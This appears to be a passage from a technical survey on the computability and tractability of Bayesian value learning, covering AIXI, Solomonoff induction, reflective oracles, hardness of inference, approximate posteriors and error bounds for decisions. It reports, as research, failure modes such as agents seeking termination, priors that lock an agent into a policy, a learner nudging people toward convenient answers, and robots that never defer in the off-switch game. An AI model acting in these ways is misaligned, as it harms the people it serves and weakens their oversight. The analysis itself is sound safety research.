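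The original definition of AIXI is another level harder to compute because it counts rewards only in futures that never end. This also leads to odd choices, such as taking a reward of 0.01 followed by an eternity without reward over a reward of 1 after which the world ends. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward received, and its near-optimal version is limit computable for every universal machine.

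AIXI is uncomputable because it learns with a prior over all programs. Looking ahead is not the cause, as the last row shows, since an agent that already knows a computable environment can plan near-optimally with an ordinary program. Requiring only near-optimality does not remove the difficulty, because for some universal machines even an agent within 1/9 of the best possible value would have to solve the halting problem.

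### The contrary tea drinker

A limit-computable learner is of little use when a choice has to be made, because it has no way to check whether its current estimate is accurate. No computable learner can learn everything the mixture can, as Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

For any computable predictor, we can imagine a person who always defies it. The person takes tea if the predictor gives tea a probability below one half, and coffee otherwise. Since the predictor is computable, so is the person's sequence of choices. But the predictor never gives the actual choice a probability above one half, so it gives the first $n$ choices together a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, and the infinite sequence a probability of zero.

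The defiant sequence can be very simple. The rule from the discussion of exchangeable observations gives tea a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ teas in $n$ choices. It starts at 1/2, so the person takes coffee. The rule then gives tea 1/3, so the person takes tea. That brings the probability back to 1/2, so the person takes coffee again, and so on. The person simply alternates between coffee and tea, yet the rule never gives the drink they take next a probability above one half.

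A designer can repair this case by adding "coffee and tea in turn" to the hypotheses. The repaired predictor is still computable, so it has its own defiant sequence, and the same is true after any number of repairs. More powerful computation doesn't help either. A halting oracle makes $M$'s predictions computable, but programs with the same oracle can generate sequences that defy them. Sterkenburg notes that the same argument applies at every level of the hierarchy.

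### Universal or usable

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses Putnam's argument against two common defences of the universal prior. Critics object that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. After ten teas, for example, most programming languages make "always tea" shorter than "ten teas and then coffee", but a contrived language can reverse this. Defenders reply that all universal priors dominate one another, so their predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that the prior is uncomputable, and defenders reply that a program can approximate it.

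Neth argues that the two replies don't work together. Every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations may exclude different sequences. When they do, the approximations no longer dominate one another and aren't guaranteed to converge.

The alternating drinker shows that two learners can move toward complete disagreement on the same evidence. Suppose one learner uses the rule above, and another gives half its prior to strict alternation and half to the same rule. If the person alternates, the second learner soon becomes nearly certain of each next drink, while the first never gives it a probability above one half. The first gives "alternates forever" a probability of zero and the second gives it a probability approaching 1, so the total variation distance between them approaches its maximum. Neth cites a theorem of Nielsen and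 Stewart that a learner in the second one's position must give some prior probability to this kind of polarisation.

A designer could force approximations to converge by requiring them all to exclude the same sequences. But that would mean assuming the world won't follow certain computable patterns, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

Solomonoff was untroubled by this and called the uncomputable prior a "gold standard" for practical methods. A defender might add that the ideal prior holds the learner's real probabilities and that the computed figures only approximate them. Neth answers that it is unclear what would make this true of a physical agent, which can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior. Sterkenburg argues that a learner approximating $M$ must at some point stop and act on its current estimate. If a program decides when to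 stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and so has a defiant sequence; otherwise, no machine can carry out the procedure.

Genewein and colleagues treat the ideal as something to approach. They describe training large models to predict text as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale, although they concede that the arguments are incomplete and that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (October 2026) reports that approximation can preserve average performance while substantially degrading performance on individual tasks. This is tolerable in text prediction, but a good average over possible people is less useful when a value learner serves one person, because that person may be one of the badly served cases.

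I would not read Neth's dilemma as an argument against approximating, however.

A computable prior can include any finite list of patterns, and the dominance bound then holds for every pattern on the list. But the designer has to think of those patterns, so the choice of hypotheses matters as much as it did before.

### When a hypothesis stops predicting

An agent that acts on a semimeasure has to interpret the lost probability. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) address this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, while extending AIXI from rewards to general utility functions, which assign a number to a whole history of actions and observations. They think the extension could be important for alignment because it would let users specify what the agent should pursue.

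On one reading, a program that stops producing output predicts that the history ends there, which for the agent means death. The utility function must then also assign values to histories that end. On the other reading, the lack of output represents ignorance. Something will happen next, but the hypothesis doesn't specify what, so the lost probability could belong to any continuation. The agent then has a set of possible probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the policy's lowest expected utility across the set.

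Their example is an environment with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward in round $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its value. Always taking action 1 is worth $\sum_t 2^{-t}=1$. Under the death reading, always taking action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2=\frac23$$

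so the agent prefers action 1.

Under the ignorance reading, action 2 is worth more than 2/3, as Wyeth and Hutter point out, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Even in the worst continuation, the agent goes on receiving 1 per round. Adding these payments gives

$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\left(2^{-t}\cdot2+(1-2^{-t})\cdot1\right)=\frac43$$

and the agent now prefers action 2. The same probabilities and rewards thus lead to opposite choices. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would pay nothing forever, and the two readings would agree.

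Under the death reading, the zero point of the reward scale also matters. If we subtract 3 from every reward, always taking action 1 is worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent now seeks termination. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that found such suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are all negative. They know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

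The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. Suppose the utility function is nonnegative, lower semicomputable (a program can approach it from below), and continuous (a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy). Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the distribution over histories is also lower semicomputable, then so are the worst-case expected utility of a policy and the value of the best policy. While a program is still running, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation of its history. Further output can only rule out continuations, so the estimate never decreases.

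Under the death reading, negative rewards make a history that seems to have ended look better than one that continues, so the estimate of expected utility falls when another percept appears. Expected utility under this reading is therefore not lower semicomputable in general.

Continuity also ensures that a best policy exists. Without discounting, an agent that can claim a single reward of $1-1/t$ in any round $t$ always does better by waiting one more round, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

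These results are of limited help to a value learner. Conditioning on what the agent has seen often destroys lower semicomputability, because it brings back the ratio. Wyeth and Hutter avoid this problem for a fixed utility function, since a policy that is best at the start almost surely remains best, and the agent can compare policies without dividing. But Dewey's agent scores a history by averaging utility functions with the weights $P(U\mid h)$, and under a universal prior those weights are themselves ratios, so the score does not in general meet the theorem's conditions.

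### A prior that enforces any policy

A poor choice of universal machine does limited damage to a predictor, because the predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted. But an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) uses this difference to construct, for any computable policy, a universal prior that makes AIXI keep to that policy.

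The construction adds a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the rest of the mixture while the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever deviates, this hypothesis predicts that it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. The prior puts most of its weight on this hypothesis and some on every other, so the prior still counts as universal. The agent can test the hell hypothesis only by deviating, because until then it predicts the same observations as the ordinary mixture and no evidence can shift the odds between them.

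Suppose the agent assigns hell a probability of 0.99 and expects an average reward of 0.3 from the chosen policy. It expects an average reward of at most 0.01 from departing, so it follows the policy indefinitely, even if departing would have given it a reward of 1 in every round. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent departs only when it expects very little reward from the policy, since it then has little to lose. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, every policy is optimal under some universal prior.

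A value learner could have a milder version of this superstition. If its prior makes it nearly certain that a person who is asked a question will leave for good, it will forever guess which drink the person wants instead of asking, and so never discover that people don't mind being asked. Infinite computing power wouldn't help, because the learner already conditions correctly on its evidence and the problem is its prior.

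Exploration can correct an agent's false belief that an action will be punished. Leike and Hutter give a limit-computable agent that combines AIXI with periods of deliberate exploration, and its value converges on average to the best possible. But the agent learns that a threat is empty by taking the forbidden action, which is a poor method when some threats are real.

### Hypotheses that contain the learner

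The universal prior leaves out the learner itself. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI's hypotheses are computable environments and AIXI is not computable, so no hypothesis describes a world with AIXI in it. No hypothesis describes a person who reasons as powerfully as AIXI, either. This matters for assistance games. In the office-supplies example, the human made one paperclip and one staple because they could predict what the robot would infer. If the robot's inference is uncomputable, no computable model of a human can predict it exactly in every case.

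Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Each player needs a prior that gives positive probability to the other's actual behaviour, which itself depends on a prior that must meet the same requirement. A halting oracle only moves the problem up a level, as we saw with the contrary tea drinker.

Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. In Kusum's definition (*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, 2026), a program may ask the oracle whether a given program, which may consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any probability of yes.

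Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle may answer at random in that boundary case, so the answer is consistent.

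When a program might never produce its next digit, the oracle's answers also divide the missing probability between 0 and 1, so every hypothesis becomes a proper probability distribution. The resulting class contains a reflective predictor that dominates every member of the class, including itself, and whose forecasts can be used in further hypotheses. $M$ also belongs to its own class, but its predictions can't be used this way because they are harder to compute than the class allows.

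Kusum uses this to show that the reflective predictor can learn rules that cover only part of the data. Suppose a person drinks tea exactly when it rains, and the weather follows no computable pattern. A record that alternates weather and drinks is then uncomputable, although the drinks are trivial to predict from the weather. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that $M$ can fail to learn such a rule. Kusum builds a hypothesis that applies the rule to the drinks and copies the reflective predictor's own forecasts for the weather. This hypothesis belongs to the class, so the predictor dominates it and must learn the rule.

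The theorem also covers rules that only confine the next probability to a range. If $K$ is the length in bits of a program for the rule and $C$ a constant, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{(K+C)\ln2}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $K+C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 3,500 forecasts in an infinite record. This is useful for value learning because a human model usually describes how people respond to their circumstances but not where those circumstances come from.

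Some reflective oracles are limit computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses this to solve the grain of truth problem for every computable game. It constructs a class of limit-computable strategies, and players who use them assign positive probability to one another's strategies. Even when the players don't know at first what game they are in, some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. The players still can't tell when their estimates have settled.

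In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. With reflective oracles, the hypotheses can include all computable universes and universes containing other agents of the same kind, so these agents can predict one another consistently.

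An agent of this kind can learn about others from its own behaviour. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one agent each choose whether to cooperate. Standard game theory recommends defection, because each copy does better by defecting whatever the other does. An embedded agent infers that its copy will decide as it does, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues show that a universal prior encourages this reasoning in general, because a universe with similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than one with dissimilar agents.

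The same reasoning could remove a safeguard for a value learner. An exact learner had no incentive to nudge people towards convenient answers, because it could not expect its actions to move its posterior in a chosen direction. But if a learner believes that the person resembles it, its decision to serve tea becomes evidence that the person would choose tea, and the earlier argument no longer applies as it stands.

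## Can a computable posterior be approximated in reasonable time?

A computable posterior may still take too long to compute. In the earlier example of 256 yes-or-no questions, inference was feasible only if the sum in Bayes' rule could be split into small pieces. Complexity theory can show when such a shortcut is unlikely to exist, and whether accepting an approximate answer helps.

### Inference as a logic puzzle

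A Bayesian network is a compact description of a model with many variables. Each variable depends directly on only a few others, called its parents, and the joint probability is a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid \text{parents of }X_i)$$

With 256 yes-or-no variables and at most three parents each, a designer has to write down at most 2,048 numbers.

Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof encodes a logic puzzle in the network.

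Suppose a value learner is inferring which of 256 traits a person has. Each trait has prior probability 1/2, and the learner's model of the person treats each choice as ruling out some combinations of traits. For example, someone who takes green tea must like bitter drinks, dislike milk or be avoiding sugar. Each choice adds a rule of this form, and the posterior is uniform over the combinations that satisfy all the rules. Finding even one such combination is a standard NP-hard problem.

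An approximate posterior would be enough to solve the puzzle. Suppose a program could estimate the posterior for any trait to within 0.4. If its estimate for the first trait is at least 0.5, the true probability is at least 0.1, so some valid combination includes that trait. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 0.9, so some valid combination lacks it. The program can fix the first trait to match and repeat the process for the next, reaching a complete solution after 256 estimates. For this reason, approximating the posterior to within any fixed error below one half is NP-hard, as Dagum and Luby proved in 1993. According to Huggins, they also showed that a randomised method could not do this quickly with a high chance of success, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. Roth showed in 1996 that it is even harder to get within a constant factor of the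 true probability, which is as hard as counting a puzzle's solutions.

*Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that finding the single most probable hypothesis is NP-hard too, so a learner can't avoid the difficulty by doing that instead of computing probabilities. In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out that simulation needs a finite number of samples only if the probability being estimated is above zero, and that deciding whether it is above zero is itself NP-hard.

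### Easy to run, hard to reverse

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the hard puzzles might be rare. But the one-way functions mentioned earlier give models where inference is hard for typical evidence. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model that draws a random string $s$ and outputs the pair $(s,f(s))$, where $f$ is a one-way function. Sampling from this model is fast, but sampling from the posterior given only $f(s)$ requires finding an input that produces it, which would break the function.

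If $s$ represents what a person wants and $f(s)$ represents their behaviour, a learner that sees only the behaviour cannot work out $s$ in reasonable time.

Gupta and colleagues extend the example to diffusion models, neural networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. Engineers use these models as priors, for example to reconstruct a medical scan from partial measurements. They construct a prior that a network of moderate size can represent and sample from quickly. Yet if one-way functions exist, every algorithm for sampling its posterior takes more than polynomial time, even if it is allowed to fail in a tenth of cases. If some one-way function takes exponential time to reverse, rejection sampling is close to the best general method. The measurements in this construction are noisy, so the noise that made the halting construction's posterior computable doesn't make sampling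 this one fast.

There is no particular reason to think that human behaviour encrypts human wants. Bayesian inverse planning is a standard model of how people infer one another's goals. In this model, finding the most probable combination of goals is hard in general when many goals operate at once, but it becomes tractable when that combination is very probable. A person who knows $s$ can also say what it is, so the example counts more against learning by watching people than against asking them.

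### Models with fast inference

One way to restore efficiency is to limit how the variables depend on one another. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree, in which exactly one path connects any two variables. The junction-tree method performs exact inference in time that grows exponentially with the treewidth but polynomially with the number of variables. If 256 traits form a chain, inference takes around a thousand steps. If they form a 16-by-16 grid, the treewidth is 16 and inference takes tens of millions of steps, which a laptop can handle. If every trait interacts with every other, the method takes far too long to be practical.

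In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012), Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha proved that low treewidth is the only restriction on a network's shape that guarantees fast inference. Their proof relies on a standard complexity assumption and on a graph conjecture that Chekuri and Chuzhoy later proved. To guarantee fast inference in a densely connected model, a designer must therefore restrict the probabilities themselves.

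Noise is one such restriction. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, note that the hardness results need conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Their remedy, as Huggins describes it, limits how much a variable's parents can change its probabilities. For each value of a variable, we take the ratio of its highest probability under any setting of the parents to its lowest. If these ratios stay moderate, a randomised algorithm can estimate the posterior efficiently. The strict human model above violates this condition because a choice that breaks a rule has probability zero. The Boltzmann rule with $\alpha=1$ meets it in the tea example, where the ratio is $e$.

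However, this protection weakens as evidence accumulates, because the ratios for separate observations multiply. Twenty noisy choices governed by the same rule have a combined ratio of $e^{20}$ and constrain the traits almost as tightly as one noiseless choice. A learner with many observations can therefore face the original puzzle again.

For continuous hypotheses, approximation is easier when the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere, so the distribution has only one peak. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025) proved in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* that posterior sampling from noisy linear measurements takes only polynomial time when the prior is log-concave, everywhere or locally. Their method tolerates some error in the network that represents the prior.

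In simple models of choice, where the prior over utilities is Gaussian and the person picks from a menu by the Boltzmann or probit rule, the posterior over utilities is log-concave. It may not be log-concave if the person plans several steps ahead, or if the prior has two peaks, one for each of two distinct kinds of people.

### The cost of planning

A value learner also has to choose its actions, and planning can be harder than inference. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the worst-case cost of finding an optimal plan in three settings:

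| Setting | Complexity class | Rough cost of an exact plan |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the full state (MDP) | P-complete | polynomial |
| One agent, part of the state hidden, fixed number of steps (POMDP) | PSPACE | exponential |
| A team whose members each see different things (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete | doubly exponential |

NEXP-complete problems provably need more than polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in PSPACE do too, but nobody has proved it.

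A cooperative value-learning game looks like a team problem because the human and the robot know different things, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a single-agent problem with hidden state. The number of hidden states is only the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible reward parameters. But the single agent has to choose a rule that specifies the human's action for every possible reward parameter, so it can have an enormous number of actions to choose from.

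*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) removed this obstacle. In the paper's example, a human and a robot cook together, and each can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing at every step. If there are ten possible recipes, the human has $4^{10}$ possible rules, and the reduced problem has about 4.2 million actions. But the human knows the recipe, so once we fix the robot's plan, we can compute the human's best reply directly, and the planner needs to search only the robot's four actions. The method also works for a human who follows the Boltzmann rule, and it sped up exact solvers by several orders of magnitude. The remaining problem has hidden state, so it is still hard in the worst case.

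*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives polynomial-time algorithms for a simpler kind of repeated game, in which each round consists of one human action and one reply from the assistant. Their average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The assistant observes the reward after every round instead of computing a posterior. A value learner often cannot observe the reward, because it depends on wants that only the person knows.

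### Ten to the four hundred houses

We can infer little from worst-case results about problems with a lot of structure. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a person construct a house in a simplified Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan. The world is an 11-by-10-by-10 grid in which each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air, so there are over $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

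The system extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by searching ahead with the help of a neural network. AlphaZero is given the rules and the objective, but an assistant has to infer the person's goal and next action. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict both from the history of play, and the search uses these predictions to evaluate possible actions.

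The network outputs a separate distribution over block types for each cell, which takes about 11,000 numbers, rather than a probability for each complete house. These distributions cannot express the belief that a wall is either all brick or all wood. They are enough to compute the expected reward of placing a block, because the game scores blocks one at a time.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested their assistant, AssistanceZero, with a simulated human. Alone, the simulated human completed 71% of the house using 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80%, and the human used 158 actions. AssistanceZero itself built 27% of the house, while an assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built at most 7% even after tuning. In a study with real people, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant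 trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

This shows that an approximate learner can be useful with a vast number of goals if the goals resemble those in its training data. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. The method does not bound the prediction error for an unusual house.

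### The cost of reaching agreement

Even with unlimited computation, the need to communicate would impose a different kind of limit. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much people and machines must communicate before they agree. In this model, $N$ agents consider $M$ objectives, each of which assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of $D$ possible states. The agents exchange messages and update by Bayes' rule. They agree once their expected scores for every objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability above $1-\delta$.

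If two agents share a prior, the number of messages they need doesn't depend on $D$ at all. Nayebi doesn't assume a shared prior, since people and machines are unlikely to start with one. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that for some objectives and priors, every method of reaching agreement requires on the order of

$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

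bits of communication. A stronger bound applies to a restricted class of methods, in which the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way and no message changes the relative probabilities too sharply. If $\nu$ measures how far apart the original priors are, these methods need on the order of

$$M N^2\left(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\right)$$

bits. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, and the number of messages it needs grows in proportion to $D$.

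Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should seek agreement on a short list. The first bound supports this conclusion only if the full list is extremely long. For two agents, ten objectives and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is a few hundred bits, up to a constant factor. The dependence on $D$ is more worrying, because 256 yes-or-no traits give $2^{256}$ states. But Nayebi has proved that dependence only for the restricted class, so some other method might avoid it. The framework also measures agreement rather than accuracy, and a human and a machine can agree on a mistaken estimate.

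Nayebi (2025) finds that agents with limited computing power can still reach agreement with high probability, but with additional slowdowns exponential in the size of the task space and in the numbers of agents and tasks.

### Four ways to approximate a posterior

**Markov chain Monte Carlo** takes a random walk through the hypotheses. At each step it proposes a small change to the current hypothesis and accepts or rejects the change by comparing the two hypotheses. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler works this way. Under mild conditions, the share of time the walk spends on each hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's posterior probability. With 10,000 independent samples, the typical error in a probability near 0.9 would be 0.003.

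But successive steps are not independent, and the walk can get stuck. Suppose the posterior has one peak for tea-lovers and an equal one for coffee-lovers, and the hypotheses between them are $e^{20}$ times less probable. A walk may need hundreds of millions of small steps to cross from one peak to the other. Users commonly start several walks in different places and check for disagreement, which reveals a problem. But the walks may agree only because they all started near the same peak. Gupta and colleagues note that Langevin dynamics, a version that drifts towards more probable hypotheses, can take exponential time to converge. Particle filters, which track many weighted guesses at once, can also take exponential time, and they are exact only in the limit of infinitely many guesses.

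**Variational inference** searches a simple family of distributions for the best approximation to the posterior. It usually minimises the KL divergence from the approximation $q$ to the posterior $p$, which is large when $q$ puts much of its probability where $p$ puts little. With more computing time, the search approaches the best member of the family or a local optimum, which generally still differs from the posterior. The user can see the objective improve but not how far $q$ remains from $p$, because calculating that divergence requires the unknown denominator in Bayes' rule.

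This form of the divergence penalises $q$ for covering improbable hypotheses, so $q$ tends to be too narrow. Suppose the posterior over a person's utilities for tea and coffee is a two-dimensional bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for each drink and a correlation of 0.95. Such a correlation is natural because choices between the drinks reveal the difference in utility but not the overall level. If $q$ must treat the two utilities as independent, the best-fitting $q$ has a standard deviation of 0.31 for each. The variance of their sum is then 20 times too small, but the variance of their difference is almost twice too large. So $q$ can understate or overstate the uncertainty, depending on the question.

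**Laplace's approximation** finds the peak of the posterior and fits a bell curve with the same curvature there. It takes little computation, and in regular models it becomes accurate as data accumulate. For a fixed set of data, however, more computing time doesn't improve it. It ignores other peaks and any asymmetry.

For the person who chose tea three times in a row, the predictive rule used earlier gives an exact posterior probability of $15/16$, or 0.94, that they pick tea more often than coffee. Laplace's approximation, applied to the log-odds of choosing tea, gives 0.89. We can compare the two here because the exact answer is easy to calculate. In a larger model, the user would have to check the approximation against a slower method.

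**Amortized inference** moves most of the computation to training. A designer simulates many people and their behaviour, then trains a network to predict each person's wants from behaviour alone. The network scores best on average when its output equals the posterior, so it would converge to the posterior with unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training. After training, it responds almost instantly. AssistanceZero learns to predict the house this way. Laidlaw and colleagues found that its predictions fitted the most recent training houses too closely, and had to add a penalty to prevent this. Training doesn't get around the one-way function, because training time counts too.

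Users can test whether events that the network gives a probability of 0.9 happen nine times in ten. But a network that always output the prior, whatever the evidence, would pass this test. Good average performance is also weak evidence that the network is accurate for a particular person, especially someone unlike the simulated people.

### Is a rough posterior better than none?

Benavoli and colleagues tested several of these methods in their version of the off-switch game. They drew 1,000 utility functions at random and generated 30 noisy preferences from each. Each robot then approximated the posterior and chose whether to act, do nothing or defer to the human. One robot kept only the single most probable utility function. The others used Laplace's approximation, expectation propagation (which fits a bell curve by matching means and variances) or sampling from the exact form of the posterior.

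The robot that used a single best guess never deferred. The other three made similar decisions to one another, and the one that sampled came closest to the optimal pattern. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that "it is better to be approximately Bayesian than to ignore uncertainty entirely".

The first result necessarily follows from the paper's theorem about robots that face a fallible human. The experiment also reports only how often each robot chose each action, not how much utility was lost, so it shows that the approximate robots behave more like the ideal one but not how much the human benefits.

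The setting also favours the approximations. The simulated people were drawn from the robot's own prior, and their errors matched its model of human error exactly, so realizability held. The posterior was also log-concave, which is when a bell curve fits best. If the posterior had two separate peaks, Laplace's approximation could fit only one of them and indicate little uncertainty, and the robot would behave much like the one that used a single best guess.

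## How much error in the posterior can a safe decision tolerate?

An approximate posterior does no harm if the learner still picks the best action under the exact posterior, and little harm if it picks one almost as good. The accuracy required of the posterior therefore depends on the stakes.

### A limit on the loss

Let $P$ be the exact posterior, $Q$ the approximation and $e$ the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose all utilities lie in a range of width $R$. The approximation overestimates an action most if it moves probability from hypotheses where the action has the lowest utility to hypotheses where it has the highest. It can move at most $e$ in this way, so if $V_P(a)$ and $V_Q(a)$ are the expected utilities of action $a$ under the two posteriors,

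$$|V_Q(a)-V_P(a)|\le eR$$

Now let $a^*$ be the best action under $P$ and $b$ the action the learner picks because it is best under $Q$. The learner's loss is

$$V_P(a^*)-V_P(b)=[V_P(a^*)-V_Q(a^*)]+[V_Q(a^*)-V_Q(b)]+[V_Q(b)-V_P(b)]\le 2eR$$

The first and last brackets are each at most $eR$, and the middle one is at most zero because $b$ looked at least as good as $a^*$.

A learner can lose the full $2eR$. Suppose it must serve tea or coffee without asking, the exact posterior for tea is 0.48, and the approximation puts it just above 0.50. The error is only about 0.02, but the learner serves tea, with an expected value of 0.48, instead of coffee, with an expected value of 0.52, and so loses 0.04.

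If the learner can also ask, the same error changes its behaviour more but reduces utility less. After the learner sees tea chosen twice, the exact posterior for tea is 0.881, so asking is best, with a utility of 0.9. An error of 0.02 can raise the estimate to 0.901, and the learner then serves tea without asking. It loses only 0.019 because the two actions were nearly equal in value. The bound limits only lost utility, so it doesn't protect a designer whose reasons for wanting the learner to ask are outside the utility function.

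A learner that knows $e$ can leave a margin by serving tea only if its estimate is at least $0.9+e$. Serving tea is better than asking by 0.1 if the person prefers tea and worse by 0.9 if they don't, so an error of $e$ changes the expected difference by at most $e$. With $e=0.02$, the margin causes no loss in this example. The estimate is at most 0.901 after two tea choices, so the learner asks, and at least 0.933 after three, so it serves. With $e=0.05$, the estimate after three choices could be as low as 0.903, below the new threshold of 0.95, and the learner may lose 0.053 by asking an unnecessary question.

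### Rare hypotheses with large harms

If utilities span a range of one million, an error of 0.001 in the posterior can shift an expected utility by 1,000. Suppose an action gains 10 unless a rare hypothesis is true, in which case it loses 999,990. If the hypothesis's exact posterior probability is 0.001, the action's expected utility is −990, and the learner should do nothing. An approximation that drops the hypothesis is within 0.001 of the exact posterior on every event, but it gives the action an expected utility of 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the learner would need an error below 0.000005.

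Sampling easily misses hypotheses like this. If the probability is 1 in 50,000, the action's expected utility is −10, but 10,000 independent samples will not include the dangerous hypothesis 82% of the time.

Total variation distance is a poor measure of accuracy here because it treats a fall from 0.001 to 0 the same as a fall from 0.501 to 0.500. A limit on relative error would be more useful. If every probability were right to within 10%, the expected harm would also be right to within 10%, however severe the possible harm. But Roth's result, mentioned earlier, shows that this kind of accuracy is even harder to achieve in general.

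An exact posterior is sufficient for every decision, so a designer can separate inference from choice. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) points out that this separation is no longer optimal with an approximate posterior, because standard methods fit the whole posterior without guaranteeing accuracy in the regions that matter most for the decision. The paper's remedy is loss calibration, which fits the approximation partly by the expected utility of the decisions it leads to. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) applies the same idea to expectation propagation. Loss calibration works best when the designer can say in advance which mistakes are serious. A value learner is uncertain about that too, since the hypothesis it drops may be the only one under which an outcome is a catastrophe.

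### Utilities without limit

If utilities are unbounded, $R$ is infinite and no positive error is small enough to be safe. Moving probability $e$ onto a hypothesis with utility $-1/e^2$ lowers expected utility by about $1/e$, which grows as $e$ shrinks.

Under a universal prior, even the exact expected utilities may not exist. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities under such a prior if and only if it is bounded. When utility is unbounded, a short program can describe an outcome of enormous utility, and the largest utility that $n$ bits can describe grows faster than any computable function of $n$. The proof uses this to construct a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the terms of the expected utility sum do not approach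 zero.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) concludes that expected utility gives an agent no way to choose between policies if its utility function is unbounded, computable and dependent on what it perceives. He considers several solutions, including a smaller class of hypotheses and an uncomputable utility function, but suggests that the simplest may be a bounded utility function. Wyeth and Hutter's continuous utility functions are already bounded, because their agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts.

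A bound makes the learner treat all outcomes beyond it as equally bad. Tightening the bound reduces $eR$ but makes the learner indifferent between more disasters.

Expected utility can also fail to converge even when the probabilities do. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives an example in which nearly all programs in a population approach the same level of fitness, but a small chance of one catastrophic program could drive expected utility to minus infinity. The paper proves that expected utility converges if the average utility at each fitness level is bounded and varies continuously with fitness.

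### Overconfidence and the off switch

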